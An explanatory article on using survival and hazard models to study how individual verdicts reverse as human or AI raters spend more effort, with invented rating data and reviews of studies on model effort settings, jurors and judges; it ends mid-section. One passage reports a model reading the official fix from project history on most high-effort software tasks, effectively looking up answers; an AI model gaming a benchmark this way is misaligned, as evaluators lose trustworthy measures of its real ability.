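# Survival and hazard models of how individual verdicts reverse as raters spend more effort

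## Following a single verdict as the rater works longer

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies whether an event happens and how long it takes. Researchers use it to study events such as deaths, marriages and divorces. Here the event is a change of verdict. A rater, who may be a person or an AI model, looks at an item for a minute and gives a verdict, which is a categorical judgment such as accept or reject. The rater then works longer on the same item and gives a verdict again, perhaps several times. An effort level is the amount of time, care or computation the rater has put in when a verdict is recorded. A rater's verdicts on an item, in order, form a verdict trajectory, and a change between two successive recorded levels is a reversal. Survival and hazard models estimate how likely a reversal is at each level, and what the pattern so far implies about effort levels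 not yet tried.

Whether a verdict would reverse with more effort matters particularly to people who rely on human judgment to evaluate AI, because many of the tasks they judge are what Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call fuzzy: they lack clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Without an answer key, the natural way to show that a quick verdict was mistaken is to produce a slower one that contradicts it. But if the slower verdict would itself flip after another hour, the contradiction is weak evidence that the quick one was wrong. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an early call for experiments on human judges, defines the right answer as the one a person would give with all the world's knowledge and arbitrarily long to think, but cautions that this may not be well defined for real people.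 The same worry came up in the comments under a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues on using AI to help human raters. They wanted incentives for reflective thinking over snap judgments, and a commenter replied that people aren't that consistent even in a neutral setting.

### Eight invented trajectories

Suppose two raters, P and Q, judge items 1 to 4 and give a verdict on each after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes of work. In the invented data below, P3 is rater P's trajectory on item 3, A means accept and R means reject.

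| Trajectory | 1 min | 2 min | 4 min | 8 min | 16 min | 32 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| P2 | R | A | A | A | A | A |
| P3 | A | R | R | A | A | A |
| P4 | A | A | R | A | R | R |
| Q1 | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Q2 | R | R | R | R | R | R |
| Q3 | A | A | R | R | R | R |
| Q4 | R | R | R | A | A | R |
| *Accept verdicts, of 8* | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| *Reversals since the level before* | – | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

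A quarter of the verdicts changed between 1 minute and 2 minutes, but the total stayed at five accepts because P2 went from reject to accept and P3 went from accept to reject. The change in the total is the net change, and the number of individual reversals is the gross change. From 1 minute to 32, the net change is a loss of one accept, while the gross change is nine reversals. Rater P's verdicts account for six of those reversals, but P's net change is zero, with three accepts out of four at both the start and the end.

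Comparing each trajectory's first verdict with its last recovers some of this. The comparison identifies P2, P4 and Q3, which end on a different verdict from the one they started with. It misses P3 and Q4, which changed verdict but ended on their first one, and it shows P4's three reversals as a single change.

The example also shows why the choice of "careful" level matters. The measured error rate of quick verdicts depends on where the researcher stops, so it doesn't describe quick judgment alone. The 2-minute verdicts contradict two of the eight 1-minute verdicts, while those at 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes contradict four, three, four and three. P4's 1-minute accept looks mistaken at 4 minutes, correct at 8, and mistaken again at 16. Q4's 1-minute reject would also have counted as an error if the study had stopped at 16 minutes, but rater Q rejects the item again at 32.

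Some switches in a table like this may not come from the added minutes, because people also change their ratings of identical material when nobody asks them to work harder. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at data of the kind developers use for RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on human ratings). In one public data set, they found 44 cases where the same annotator had scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the count doesn't show how common the behavior is, but the cases do show that repetition alone can move a rating a long way. Ratings can also shift in a common direction. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*,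 Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had scientists rate one human-written research idea in two sessions, and on average they scored it higher the second time.

### Hazard, risk set, survival and censoring

In *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*, Panis, Schmidt and colleagues (2020) set out the standard vocabulary for psychologists. An analyst has to decide what counts as the event, when the clock starts, and how to measure time. In their case, the event is a button press, and the clock starts when a target appears on a screen. For the invented raters, the event is a trajectory's *first* reversal, the clock starts at the 1-minute verdict, and time advances one step at each later effort level.

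The risk set at a level contains the trajectories in which the event could still be observed there. The hazard at that level is the chance of the event among those trajectories. All eight trajectories are at risk at 2 minutes, where P2 and P3 reverse, so the hazard is two in eight. That leaves six at risk at 4 minutes, where P4 and Q3 reverse. The hazard rises to two in six because the number of reversals is the same but the risk set is smaller. Four trajectories remain at risk at 8 minutes, and only Q4 reverses.

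The survival function (Panis and colleagues write "survivor function") gives the share of trajectories still free of the event after each level. Here it falls to six eighths, then four eighths, then three eighths, and stays there through 32 minutes. It carries the same information as the hazard in cumulative form, which smooths over local detail. In a hypothetical comparison by Panis and colleagues, the hazards of two conditions crossed twice but their survival functions never crossed. An analyst who wants to know whether a verdict that hasn't yet reversed is more likely to do so at the eighth minute than at the fourth should look at the hazard.

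If the event is *any* reversal, rather than only the first, P3 stays in the risk set after its switch at 2 minutes, because a trajectory that has reversed once can reverse again. All eight trajectories then stay at risk at every effort level, and three of the eight reverse at 8 minutes, compared with one in four when only first reversals are counted. The reversal hazard proper is the probability of a reversal at the next effort level given the whole trajectory so far, so it can be higher for a rater who has already reversed.

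Three trajectories, P1, Q1 and Q2, show no reversal by 32 minutes. Perhaps rater P would reject item 1 after an hour. Perhaps no amount of work would shift that verdict. Statisticians call such trajectories right-censored: the event, if it ever comes, comes after observation ends. It would be a mistake to record them as verdicts that never change. It would be just as bad to throw them out, because the other five had all reversed by 8 minutes, and a researcher left with only those would conclude that every verdict falls, and falls early. Panis and colleagues make the corresponding point about response times, where discarding the trials that run past a deadline can make the average response look faster than it is. Survival methods keep the censored cases and count them in the risk set for as long as they were under observation. (The *last* reversal is harder to handle, since even a trajectory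 full of reversals may have another one waiting beyond the maximum budget, the highest effort level in the study.)

Observed reversals are also censored, though more mildly. Q4's verdict is reject at 4 minutes and accept at 8, so it changed at some unknown time in between. Panis and colleagues call this interval censoring. They still recommend coarse time steps for most experiments, because estimating a smooth hazard in continuous time takes at least 1,000 trials for a single observer in a single condition. Here that would mean one rater judging 1,000 items six times each, which few people will do.

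### Time to a verdict is a different quantity

Researchers have applied survival analysis to court verdicts, and their studies are easy to confuse with this subject. In *The Duration of Judicial Deliberation*, Bielen, Marneffe and colleagues (2016) used archived files from the court of first instance in Antwerp to count the days between the last hearing and when the judge announced a verdict in contract and construction disputes. Their sample held 631 cases before 19 judges. In 35 of those, the judge was still deliberating when the observation period closed on 1 October 2014. The researchers kept these as censored cases because pending cases might differ systematically from decided ones.

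They estimated a "verdict hazard", the chance that a judge who has not yet ruled rules now. The hazard was lower in complicated cases. The appointment of an expert cut it by 19 percent, and each additional page of summary pleadings cut it by about 1 percent. It was 25 percent higher for judges who had once been judicial interns. The survival curve declines gently for twenty days, drops sharply at around thirty, and then declines gently again. Since 2007, Belgian procedure has required a verdict within thirty days, and court clerks keep a list of overdue cases, so much of that drop probably reflects the rule and not the time it takes to think a case through.

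In the Antwerp data, each case has only one recorded verdict, and the event is its arrival. The file doesn't show whether the judge leaned toward the plaintiff for three weeks before changing sides. The invented data record reversals, but every trajectory has its first verdict at 1 minute, so an analysis of time to first verdict would give eight identical durations and miss all nine reversals.

A high verdict hazard means the judge rules quickly, while a high reversal hazard means the verdict is unstable. Nearly every judge rules eventually, so the survival curve for a first verdict falls toward zero. Some verdicts may never change, however, so the curve for a first reversal may level off well above zero. It seems to level off at three eighths in the example, but three trajectories and two further levels are too few to confirm this.

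Bielen and colleagues use the word "reversal" to mean a higher court overturning the judge. Among 92 appealed cases, rulings that took 14 days longer to deliberate were 11 percent less likely to be overturned. This is some evidence that slower rulings hold up better before a different judge, but the sample is small and the study was not an experiment. The Antwerp files can't show whether the first judge would have ruled differently after another fortnight.

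### What researchers have fitted so far

A repeat search of preprints and biomedical papers found no published study that fits the full model to data like the eight trajectories, in which the same rater gives verdicts on the same item at rising effort levels. The full model includes a hazard at each level, random effects for raters and items (deviations specific to each one, treated as draws from a distribution), and an allowance for the maximum budget. The search was small and could have missed a study that uses different terms. Psychologists, for example, tend to write about "changes of mind".

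Parts of such a model exist. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* contains a regression for the probability that a participant in a perceptual task abandons an initial decision, with an effect specific to each participant. Changes of mind were more frequent after slow first responses, whereas earlier studies had linked them to fast ones. The regression treats each initial decision separately and includes no series of effort levels, so it can't show whether the hazard of reversal rises or falls with effort. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* also has only two points per trajectory, a moral decision and a second decision on the same case. Participants reversed 6.35 percent of the time on average, but two decisions can't show whether that rate would shrink at a third or fourth attempt.

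*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival models to 36,951 conversational turns from nine language models. It measures time in turns of a chat in which a user applies adversarial pressure, so a model that gives way has met more opposition but has not necessarily done more work. The nearest design to a verdict trajectory is in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), where the researchers interrupt a model's chain of reasoning at successive steps and elicit its current answer. However, they track the probability that this answer is correct, which can stay level while the answers change. They also use "verdict" differently, to mean the probability at a given step that the model's *final* answer will be correct.

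## What counts as a reversal and how effort is measured

In the table of eight invented trajectories, every verdict is plainly an accept or a reject, and effort is a number of minutes. In a real study, the researcher has to choose how to classify verdicts and how to measure effort, and both choices affect the number of reversals.

A reversal is a change of category, so what counts as one depends on the category boundaries. If a rater scores items from 0 to 100 and the cutoff is 50, a change from 52 to 48 is a reversal, but a change from 95 to 55 is not. The count also depends on how the analyst treats abstentions. A rater who answers "accept", "can't say", "accept" has reversed twice if "can't say" is a separate category, and not at all if it is treated as missing. Either rule is defensible if the analyst chooses it before seeing the data.

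The category should also track which option the rater chose, not its label. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, put 18 value dilemmas to nine language models, 40 times each, and swapped the labels A and B on half the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B on all 20 runs in each order. If a researcher had used one order at low effort and the other at high effort, every answer would have looked like a reversal, although the model gave the same letter throughout. The order of the options should therefore stay the same at every effort level, or vary in the same balanced way at each.

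### Minutes, settings and procedures

An effort scale can be an amount, such as minutes of work or the number of tokens (word fragments) a language model generates. Amounts let us say how much bigger one level of effort is than another. But a model can generate different numbers of tokens in the same amount of time. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) ran a model on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The average speed of a long answer fell from about 36 tokens a second to 17, so a 45-second limit allowed roughly 600 tokens instead of 1,500. Tokens are probably the better measure of a model's work. Time is often the only measure available for a person, although it includes moments when the person isn't working.

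Many AI models now have an effort setting with names like low, medium and high. The names rank the settings but don't show how far apart they are. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared settings across eight models and found that the names don't match up well. GLM-5.2 offers none, high and max, while Kimi K3 offers low, high and max. The settings also work differently. Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning, whereas Kimi K3's training penalized runs that exceeded a token budget. Sometimes even the order is wrong. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning switched off and 5.4 at low, and the "none" setting cost 4.58 times as much.

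Effort levels can also be different procedures, such as a glance, a reread, and a reread with sources. If a verdict flips when the rater opens the sources, the cause may be a new fact rather than more thought, and there is no level halfway between a reread and a reread with sources. An effort setting can hide the same kind of change. In one set of software-repair tasks, the project history contained the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at "xhigh", the highest setting they tried for that model, so part of the extra effort went into looking up the answer.

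### Why the spacing of levels matters

The measured hazard of a first reversal depends on how far apart the researcher records verdicts. Suppose a rater who hasn't yet reversed has a 2 percent chance of doing so in each further minute, however long the work has lasted. If the researcher records verdicts every four minutes, the hazard is 8 percent at each step. If the researcher records them at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, the hazard rises from 2 percent to 4, 8, 15 and 28 percent because the steps get longer, which can make the verdict look less and less stable. In general, a constant hazard of *h* per unit becomes 1 − (1 − *h*)^*k* over a step of *k* units.

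Suppose the hazard of reversal is 10 percent for each doubling of effort. The hazard is then constant per doubling, but per minute it falls from 10 percent in the second minute to about 0.7 percent between minutes 16 and 32. The same data can therefore show reversals becoming rarer per minute but not per doubling. Anyone who reports a hazard "per level" has to also report how much effort separates the levels.

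Doublings are a convenient unit of effort because eleven recordings, each at twice the effort of the last, cover everything from one minute to about seventeen hours. They also suit the guess that going from 1 minute to 2 matters more than going from 31 to 32. And they don't depend on the unit of measurement. If a rater works at a steady speed, twice the minutes is also twice the tokens, so fast and slow raters can share a scale. Whether the hazard is constant per doubling still has to be tested with data. The scale also can't represent zero effort.

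Converting named effort settings into doublings requires a separate measurement for each model and kind of task. On tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that going from low to xhigh multiplied its average cost by 2.51 on Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and by 4.54 on SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs). If we use cost to measure effort, the same three steps amount to 1.3 doublings on Terminal-Bench and 2.2 on SWE-Bench Pro.

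### Continuing a line of thought or starting afresh

The invented raters kept working on the same item, so each verdict built on their earlier work. This design tests whether a verdict survives further work by the rater who gave it. Most studies of AI models instead send the item again at each effort level, and the model starts from nothing. They test whether a rater told to work harder from the beginning would have reached a different verdict.

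A serious problem with fresh runs is that a model can give different answers to the same question at the same setting. Suppose it accepts an item with probability 0.8 on every run, whatever the effort. Two independent runs give accept then reject with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and reject then accept with the same probability. The two verdicts differ 32 percent of the time, even though effort has no effect on them.

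Over six levels this adds up to an average of 1.6 reversals per item, and about 74 percent of trajectories contain at least one. The hazard of a *first* reversal falls from 32 percent at the second level to 24 percent at the third and 21 percent at the fourth, then approaches 20 percent. It falls because early reversals remove most of the trajectories that began with the less likely verdict, and the rest are less likely to reverse. A researcher could easily mistake this decline for verdicts settling down as effort rises.

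The remedy is to run the same item more than once at each of the two effort levels being compared, and use the disagreement between repeats at the same level as a baseline. If the item is accepted with probability *p* at the lower level and *q* at the higher one, runs from different levels disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), while the average disagreement within the two levels is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (*p* − *q*)².

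Suppose more effort raises the probability of an accept from 0.8 to 0.9. Two runs at the lower level disagree 32 percent of the time and two at the higher level disagree 18 percent of the time, so the correct baseline for comparing the levels is the average, 25 percent. Runs from different levels disagree 26 percent of the time. The one-point excess is the square of the 0.1 shift, and detecting it would take many runs. A researcher who had repeated only the lower level would use 32 percent as the baseline and find fewer reversals than chance produces. If effort instead moved the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the disagreement would be 68 percent against a baseline of 32, which is much easier to detect. Averaged over many items, the excess is the average squared shift, so items that move toward accept don't cancel items that move toward reject.

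The repeats should also be close in time to the runs they check, because companies can change a model without changing its name. Barazandeh and colleagues collected one set of medium-effort answers about 13 hours after the low-effort ones, and they acknowledge that the comparison can't separate effort from changes at the provider. As part of a larger comparison of AI judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) sent the requests for 106 submissions, a tenth of the total, a second time to see how far verdicts moved when nothing had changed. But this baseline is for judges that read a whole rubric at once, and their comparison of medium and high effort used judges that took one criterion at a time.

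*Late but Valuable* also contains a design that removes run-to-run variation. In its task, a model must accept or reject simulated laboratory samples before a deadline, and the system rejects any sample whose answer is late. In the first version, the model gave a new answer at each deadline from 2.1 to 60 seconds. Letting the model think first helped much more at 60 seconds than at 2.1, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the short deadline had discarded good answers or the model had given different ones. So they collected a single set of answers, recorded when each arrived, and applied the shorter deadlines to that set. In such a replay, an item can go from reject at 2.1 seconds to accept at 60 even though the model answered only once. The early "reject" is the system's default, so a reversal model should leave it out.

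### Tasks gained and lost between settings

A model can fail tasks at a higher effort setting that it solved at a lower one. Sun and colleagues compared settings task by task, recording whether each answer passed a test. This outcome is not quite a verdict, since a model can switch from one wrong answer to another without changing it, but changes in the outcome can be counted in the same way as reversals. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, gaining five tasks and losing eight. All eight models failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest.

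A large improvement can include losses on individual questions. The model Inkling had four attempts at each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. Going from low to medium effort raised the number solved by 16. Inkling gained 21 questions and lost five, failing all four attempts at medium effort on each of the five.

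Because of cost, the researchers ran each agent task (those where the model works through many steps with tools) only once per setting. They warn that no single run is conclusive and that a loss can occur even when effort hasn't lowered the chance of success. The Terminal-Bench figures support this warning. The 13 changed outcomes split eight to five, and 13 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 58 percent of the time. If every task had the same 84 percent chance of success on any run, two runs at the same setting would differ on about 24 tasks, more than the 13 observed. Tasks vary in difficulty, so the expected number is below 24, but only repeated runs could show how far below.

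As a check, the researchers used published results on another benchmark, DeepSWE, with four runs per task at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 and lost 12 from high to xhigh. This stricter criterion doesn't eliminate losses due to chance. A task with a 20 percent success rate on each run has a 59 percent chance of at least one success in four, so it would look lost between two identical settings 24 percent of the time. The researchers say that the losses persist "at rates comparable to chance", so they call them observed reversals and don't claim a systematic decline.

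The evidence for gains is better because it includes a comparison with a second try at the same effort. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6-sol had a success rate of 59.6 percent with two attempts at low effort, and 76.8 percent when the second attempt was at xhigh instead. A second chance alone can't explain that difference, so these results support the idea that more effort turns some failures into successes. They don't show whether it turns any successes into failures.

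### Requested effort and spent effort

A model may not follow the effort setting it is given. Won and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 each of their 18 dilemmas 40 times at each of five effort settings and counted how often it did any visible reasoning before answering.

| Effort setting | Runs with reasoning, of 720 | Average concentration of choices |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0 | 0.947 |
| medium | 0 | 0.961 |
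| high | 24 | 0.956 |
| xhigh | 81 | 0.925 |
| max | 157 | 0.936 |

Concentration is 1 if the model always picks the same side of a dilemma and 0 if it splits evenly. It hardly changed as effort increased. But the step from low to medium effort added no reasoning, so it can't be used to measure how reasoning affects a verdict. Even at max effort, nearly four in five runs contained no reasoning. Concentration also ignores direction. If the model went from favoring one side of a dilemma 97 percent of the time to favoring the other side just as strongly, concentration would not change. A study of reversals would need to compare the probabilities for each dilemma separately.

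The effort spent also varies from item to item under a single setting. At max effort, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned on 32 of 40 runs of one dilemma and on none of the runs for nine others. The same model also reasoned more often with English prompts (562 of 720 runs) than with Korean prompts (150 of 717).

The analyst can compare verdicts by requested setting or by tokens spent, much as a drug trial can compare patients by the pills they were prescribed or the pills they took. The first analysis estimates what happens when someone changes the setting. The second gets closer to the effect of the work, but models may spend more tokens on harder items, and difficulty could affect reversals on its own. When Barazandeh and colleagues allowed Claude Haiku 5.5 to think before answering, 96.1 percent of the answers that met a 2.1-second deadline used no thinking tokens, while the late ones used a median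 of 225. The late answers were also worth more, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of thinking from that of task difficulty. It makes sense to record both the setting and the tokens.

### Rule application in models and in people

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, studied verdicts on whether someone had broken a rule in cases where the rule's text and purpose can conflict. For example, if an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean, a visitor in brand-new shoes violates only the rule's text, while a visitor with filthy bare feet violates only its purpose.

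The comparison is with an earlier experiment in which some people had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds. Those who waited relied more on the text and less on the purpose. The regression coefficient for the text was 0.66 after the delay and 0.48 under time pressure, and the coefficient for the purpose was 0.24 after the delay and 0.39 under time pressure.

In Study 3, Nunes and colleagues gave similar cases to five models at low, medium and high effort, with 60 runs per setting. Three models showed no detectable change. GPT-OSS found more violations at low effort than at medium or high. For Claude Sonnet 5, the weight of the text fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.76 at medium and 0.69 at high, the opposite of delay's effect on people.

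The researchers take the general stability as a sign that models apply rules fluently, without needing to deliberate. That may be right, but in their small set of extra runs, Claude Sonnet 5 produced a reasoning trace in only 3 of 24 high-effort responses. A missing trace doesn't prove that no reasoning took place, but "high" may have meant little extra work for this model. The Gemini 3.5 Flash result is more persuasive because that model produced traces for most queries and still showed no detectable change.

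The human delay isn't a pure measure of effort either, since the people who waited also had to write a short justification. If a delay works by letting people suppress an immediate moral reaction, as proposed, most reversals would fall in the first few seconds, and waiting a minute instead of 15 seconds would change little. Neither experiment can test this on individual verdicts, because different people were in the two timing conditions and the models made separate runs at each setting. Both comparisons therefore give only the net change.

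An earlier part of the same work shows that mentioning effort can shift a verdict on its own. Nunes and colleagues told models either that they had 4 seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15. Each valid answer was a single token, so neither instruction gave the models any extra computation. The choice of instruction made no difference for GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. But in cases where only the text was violated, Gemini 1.5 Pro found a violation 54 percent of the time under the first instruction and 70 percent under the second. If a study raises effort by telling the rater to think carefully, the wording itself might therefore cause some of the change in verdicts.

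### Missed reversals and spurious ones

Wider gaps between recordings hide more reversals. Two consecutive recordings show at most one reversal, and they show none if the verdict reversed an even number of times between them. If the researcher had recorded the invented verdicts only at 1, 2, 8 and 32 minutes, they would have missed P4's reject at 4 minutes and the reversals just before and after it. P4's first reversal would have moved from 4 minutes to 32, and the total for all eight trajectories would have dropped from nine to seven.

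Recording error, by contrast, adds reversals that never happened. If a rater's verdict is accept throughout and one recording in the middle is wrong, the trajectory gains two false reversals. With a 5 percent error rate at each of six recordings, about 26 percent of steady trajectories would show at least one false reversal. Recording errors can also occur when the rater is a machine. Won and colleagues found that their original software accepted any A or B anywhere in a response as the verdict. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged in 26 of 40 runs, for instance by objecting that it couldn't reduce the choice to A or B, and the software extracted a letter anyway.

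A hidden-state model can handle both problems. It assumes that the rater has an underlying verdict at each effort level, which the researcher doesn't observe directly. That verdict reverses between levels with probability *h*, and each recorded verdict differs from the underlying one with probability *e*. The calculation includes every sequence of underlying verdicts that could have produced the recordings, weighted by its probability. Statisticians use such models for the stages of a disease when the diagnostic test is imperfect, and applying them to verdicts is an analogy.

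A change that lasts is much better evidence of a real reversal than one that quickly reverts. For example, if *h* is 10 percent, *e* is 5 percent, and the recordings are accept, reject, accept, a steady accept with one slip is about four times as probable as two real reversals. With the same *h* and *e*, if the recordings are three accepts followed by three rejects, one real reversal is several hundred times as probable as three slips in a row.

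Comparing verdicts several levels apart helps to distinguish real reversals from recording slips. If a verdict is steady and the slips are independent, recordings five levels apart disagree no more often than neighbors do. Real reversals accumulate, so with a 10 percent chance of reversal per step, neighbors disagree 10 percent of the time and verdicts five levels apart disagree about 34 percent of the time. Repeats at the same level also help because they give a direct estimate of the noise. But the simple model assumes that slips are independent. If software misreads the same refusal at every level, the trajectory looks perfectly stable, and the model would treat it as real.

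### Whether asking for a verdict commits the rater

Recording verdicts more often catches more reversals, but it may also change the verdicts a rater would otherwise have given. A rater who has written "accept" after one minute may spend the next minute defending it, which would lower the hazard. The rater might instead take the repeated question as a hint that the first answer was wrong, which would raise the hazard. A rater who knows there will be five more chances may also take less care over the first verdict.

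The model studies above mostly avoid this because they make a separate request at each effort level, so the model never sees its earlier verdict. However, separate requests introduce run-to-run variation. A researcher with access to the model's reasoning should be able to avoid both problems by copying the unfinished reasoning at some point, requesting a verdict in the copy, and letting the original continue without that request.

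Researchers can't copy a person partway through a judgment, but they can test whether early questions affect later verdicts by randomly dividing raters into two groups. One group gives a verdict at all six effort levels, the other gives one only at 32 minutes, and the researchers compare the 32-minute verdicts. If early questions commit people to their first answers, the first group's final verdicts should look more like 1-minute verdicts than the second group's do. If the two groups' verdicts match, the questions probably had little effect on average, although they could still have pushed individual raters in opposite directions.

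## The reversal hazard: how likely a verdict is to change at the next effort level

A researcher who has recorded verdicts at a series of effort levels can estimate how often they change at each one. The easiest event to start with is a trajectory's first reversal. If *T* is the level where it happens, the hazard at level *j* is the probability that the first reversal comes at *j*, given that it hasn't come earlier:

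*h*ⱼ = P(*T* = *j* | *T* ≥ *j*)

A verdict gets past level *j* without a reversal only if it gets past every level up to *j*, so the survival function is a product. At 8 minutes, for example:

*S*₈ = (1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₄)(1 − *h*₈)

*Dynamic Modeling and Statistical Analysis of Event Times* (Peña, 2006) gives both definitions and then covers events that can recur, such as tumors, machine failures and software bugs. Applying the later parts of that framework to verdicts is an analogy.

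The table gives the estimates for the eight invented trajectories. Each estimate is the number of first reversals divided by the size of its risk set. The last column counts every reversal, including second and third ones.

| Level | At risk of a first reversal | First reversals | Hazard | Share never reversed | All reversals, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 8 | 2 | 2/8 | 6/8 | 2 |
| 4 min | 6 | 2 | 2/6 | 4/8 | 2 |
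| 8 min | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3 |
| 16 min | 3 | 0 | 0/3 | 3/8 | 1 |
| 32 min | 3 | 0 | 0/3 | 3/8 | 1 |

The estimated hazards of zero at 16 and 32 minutes are weak evidence that verdicts have stopped changing, because each comes from only three trajectories. Even if the true hazard at 16 minutes were 50 percent, all three verdicts would stay unchanged one time in eight.

### A regression with one row per level

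Dividing counts works for a single group of trajectories. To see whether the hazard depends on something else, such as item length, the analyst can use an ordinary regression for yes-or-no outcomes. Each trajectory gets one row for every level at which it is still at risk, and the outcome is whether it reversed there. P3 reverses at 2 minutes, so its only row is a yes. Q4 has three rows, with a no at 2 and 4 minutes and a yes at 8. P1 has five rows, all no. The eight trajectories make 24 rows with five yeses.

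This works because of how the probabilities multiply. The probability of Q4's record is (1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₄)*h*₈, and the probability of P1's is the product of all five "no" terms. Multiplying the records of all eight trajectories gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the data for any given set of hazards:

*h*₂²(1 − *h*₂)⁶ × *h*₄²(1 − *h*₄)⁴ × *h*₈(1 − *h*₈)³ × (1 − *h*₁₆)³ × (1 − *h*₃₂)³

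This expression is the same as the likelihood for 24 tosses of five differently weighted coins, and it is largest when each hazard equals the fraction in the table. Peña gives a more general version, in which each instant is a yes-or-no trial whose probability depends on everything that has happened so far.

The three censored trajectories need no special treatment. Each contributes a "no" at every level where it was observed and nothing after that, so the analyst never has to guess when it would have reversed. Q4's three rows can be treated as separate observations even though they come from the same trajectory, because each row's probability already takes the earlier rows as given. But Rater P's four trajectories may resemble each other in ways that the regression leaves out, so treating them as independent could be a mistake.

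The usual logistic form is fine when the levels are evenly spaced on the scale the analyst cares about. If they aren't, it helps to model log(−log(1 − *h*)) instead. If the hazard per minute is constant, a step of *k* minutes adds log *k* on this scale. The analyst can enter log *k* as a known term, and any remaining variation between levels is variation in the hazard per minute.

### First reversals and all reversals

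At 16 minutes, one of the eight verdicts changes (P4, for the third time), but none reverses for the first time. Someone who wants to know whether a verdict that has survived from 1 minute to 8 will survive to 16 needs the first-reversal hazard. The count of all reversals is more useful for deciding whether to double the effort again on the whole batch, because it includes verdicts that have reversed before.

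Neither number gives the share of trajectories that finish on the verdict they started with. Three of the eight trajectories never reverse, but five end on their starting verdict, because P3 and Q4 each reverse twice. A survival curve for the first reversal therefore gives only a lower limit on how many quick verdicts agree with the careful ones.

Counts of reversals also need the right denominator, as a large survey of jurors shows. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans analyzed questionnaires that 3,497 jurors filled in after felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. The jurors marked every stage of the trial at which they had changed their minds about which side they leaned toward. Sixty-two percent had changed their minds at least once. Jurors did so most often during deliberation (24 percent) and the state's testimony (18 percent).

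Those are percentages of all jurors, but only jurors who already lean toward one side can change their minds. Nine percent of jurors began leaning during the opening statements and about 37 percent during the prosecution's evidence, so at most about 46 percent had a leaning by the end of the state's testimony. If 18 percent of jurors reversed then, the hazard among jurors with a leaning was at least 39 percent. About 80 percent already had a leaning when deliberation began, and the others said they formed one there, so the hazard in deliberation was between 24 and 30 percent. By this calculation, jurors with a leaning were more likely to reverse it during the testimony than during deliberation, although more jurors changed their minds during deliberation.

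I wouldn't lean on the 39 percent, though.

Many of those jurors would have had to form a leaning and abandon it within a single stage, and some probably marked the box when they had only gone from undecided to leaning. They were also recalling the whole trial after it ended. The stages of a trial are not levels of effort in the sense used here, because testimony adds new evidence and deliberation adds other people's arguments.

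### Reversals in each direction

A verdict of accept can only change to reject, and a verdict of reject can only change to accept, so each direction has its own risk set. (With three categories there are six directions.) The invented trajectories give these counts:

| Step | Accept to reject | Reject to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 min | 1 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 to 4 min | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 to 8 min | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
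| 8 to 16 min | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| 16 to 32 min | 1 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| All steps | 5 of 24 | 4 of 16 |

Five reversals went from accept to reject and four from reject to accept. But the raters held an accept verdict more often, so accepts had more chances to change. Rejects reversed at a slightly higher rate, in 25 percent of their chances compared with 21 percent for accepts. The counts are far too small for the difference to mean anything, but the same calculation applies to a study with thousands of verdicts.

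Separate hazards also give the long-run acceptance rate. If the hazard is *a* from accept to reject and *b* from reject to accept, and neither changes with effort, the acceptance rate approaches *b*/(*a* + *b*), or about 55 percent with the hazards above. It then stays constant because equal numbers of verdicts change in each direction. About 23 percent of verdicts still reverse at every step, so a stable acceptance rate is not evidence that individual verdicts have settled.

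Studies of the US Supreme Court show how the choice of direction can affect a result. The justices vote in a private conference after hearing a case, and some change their votes before the Court announces its decision. *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court* finds that justices often switched votes in major cases from 1934 to 1936.

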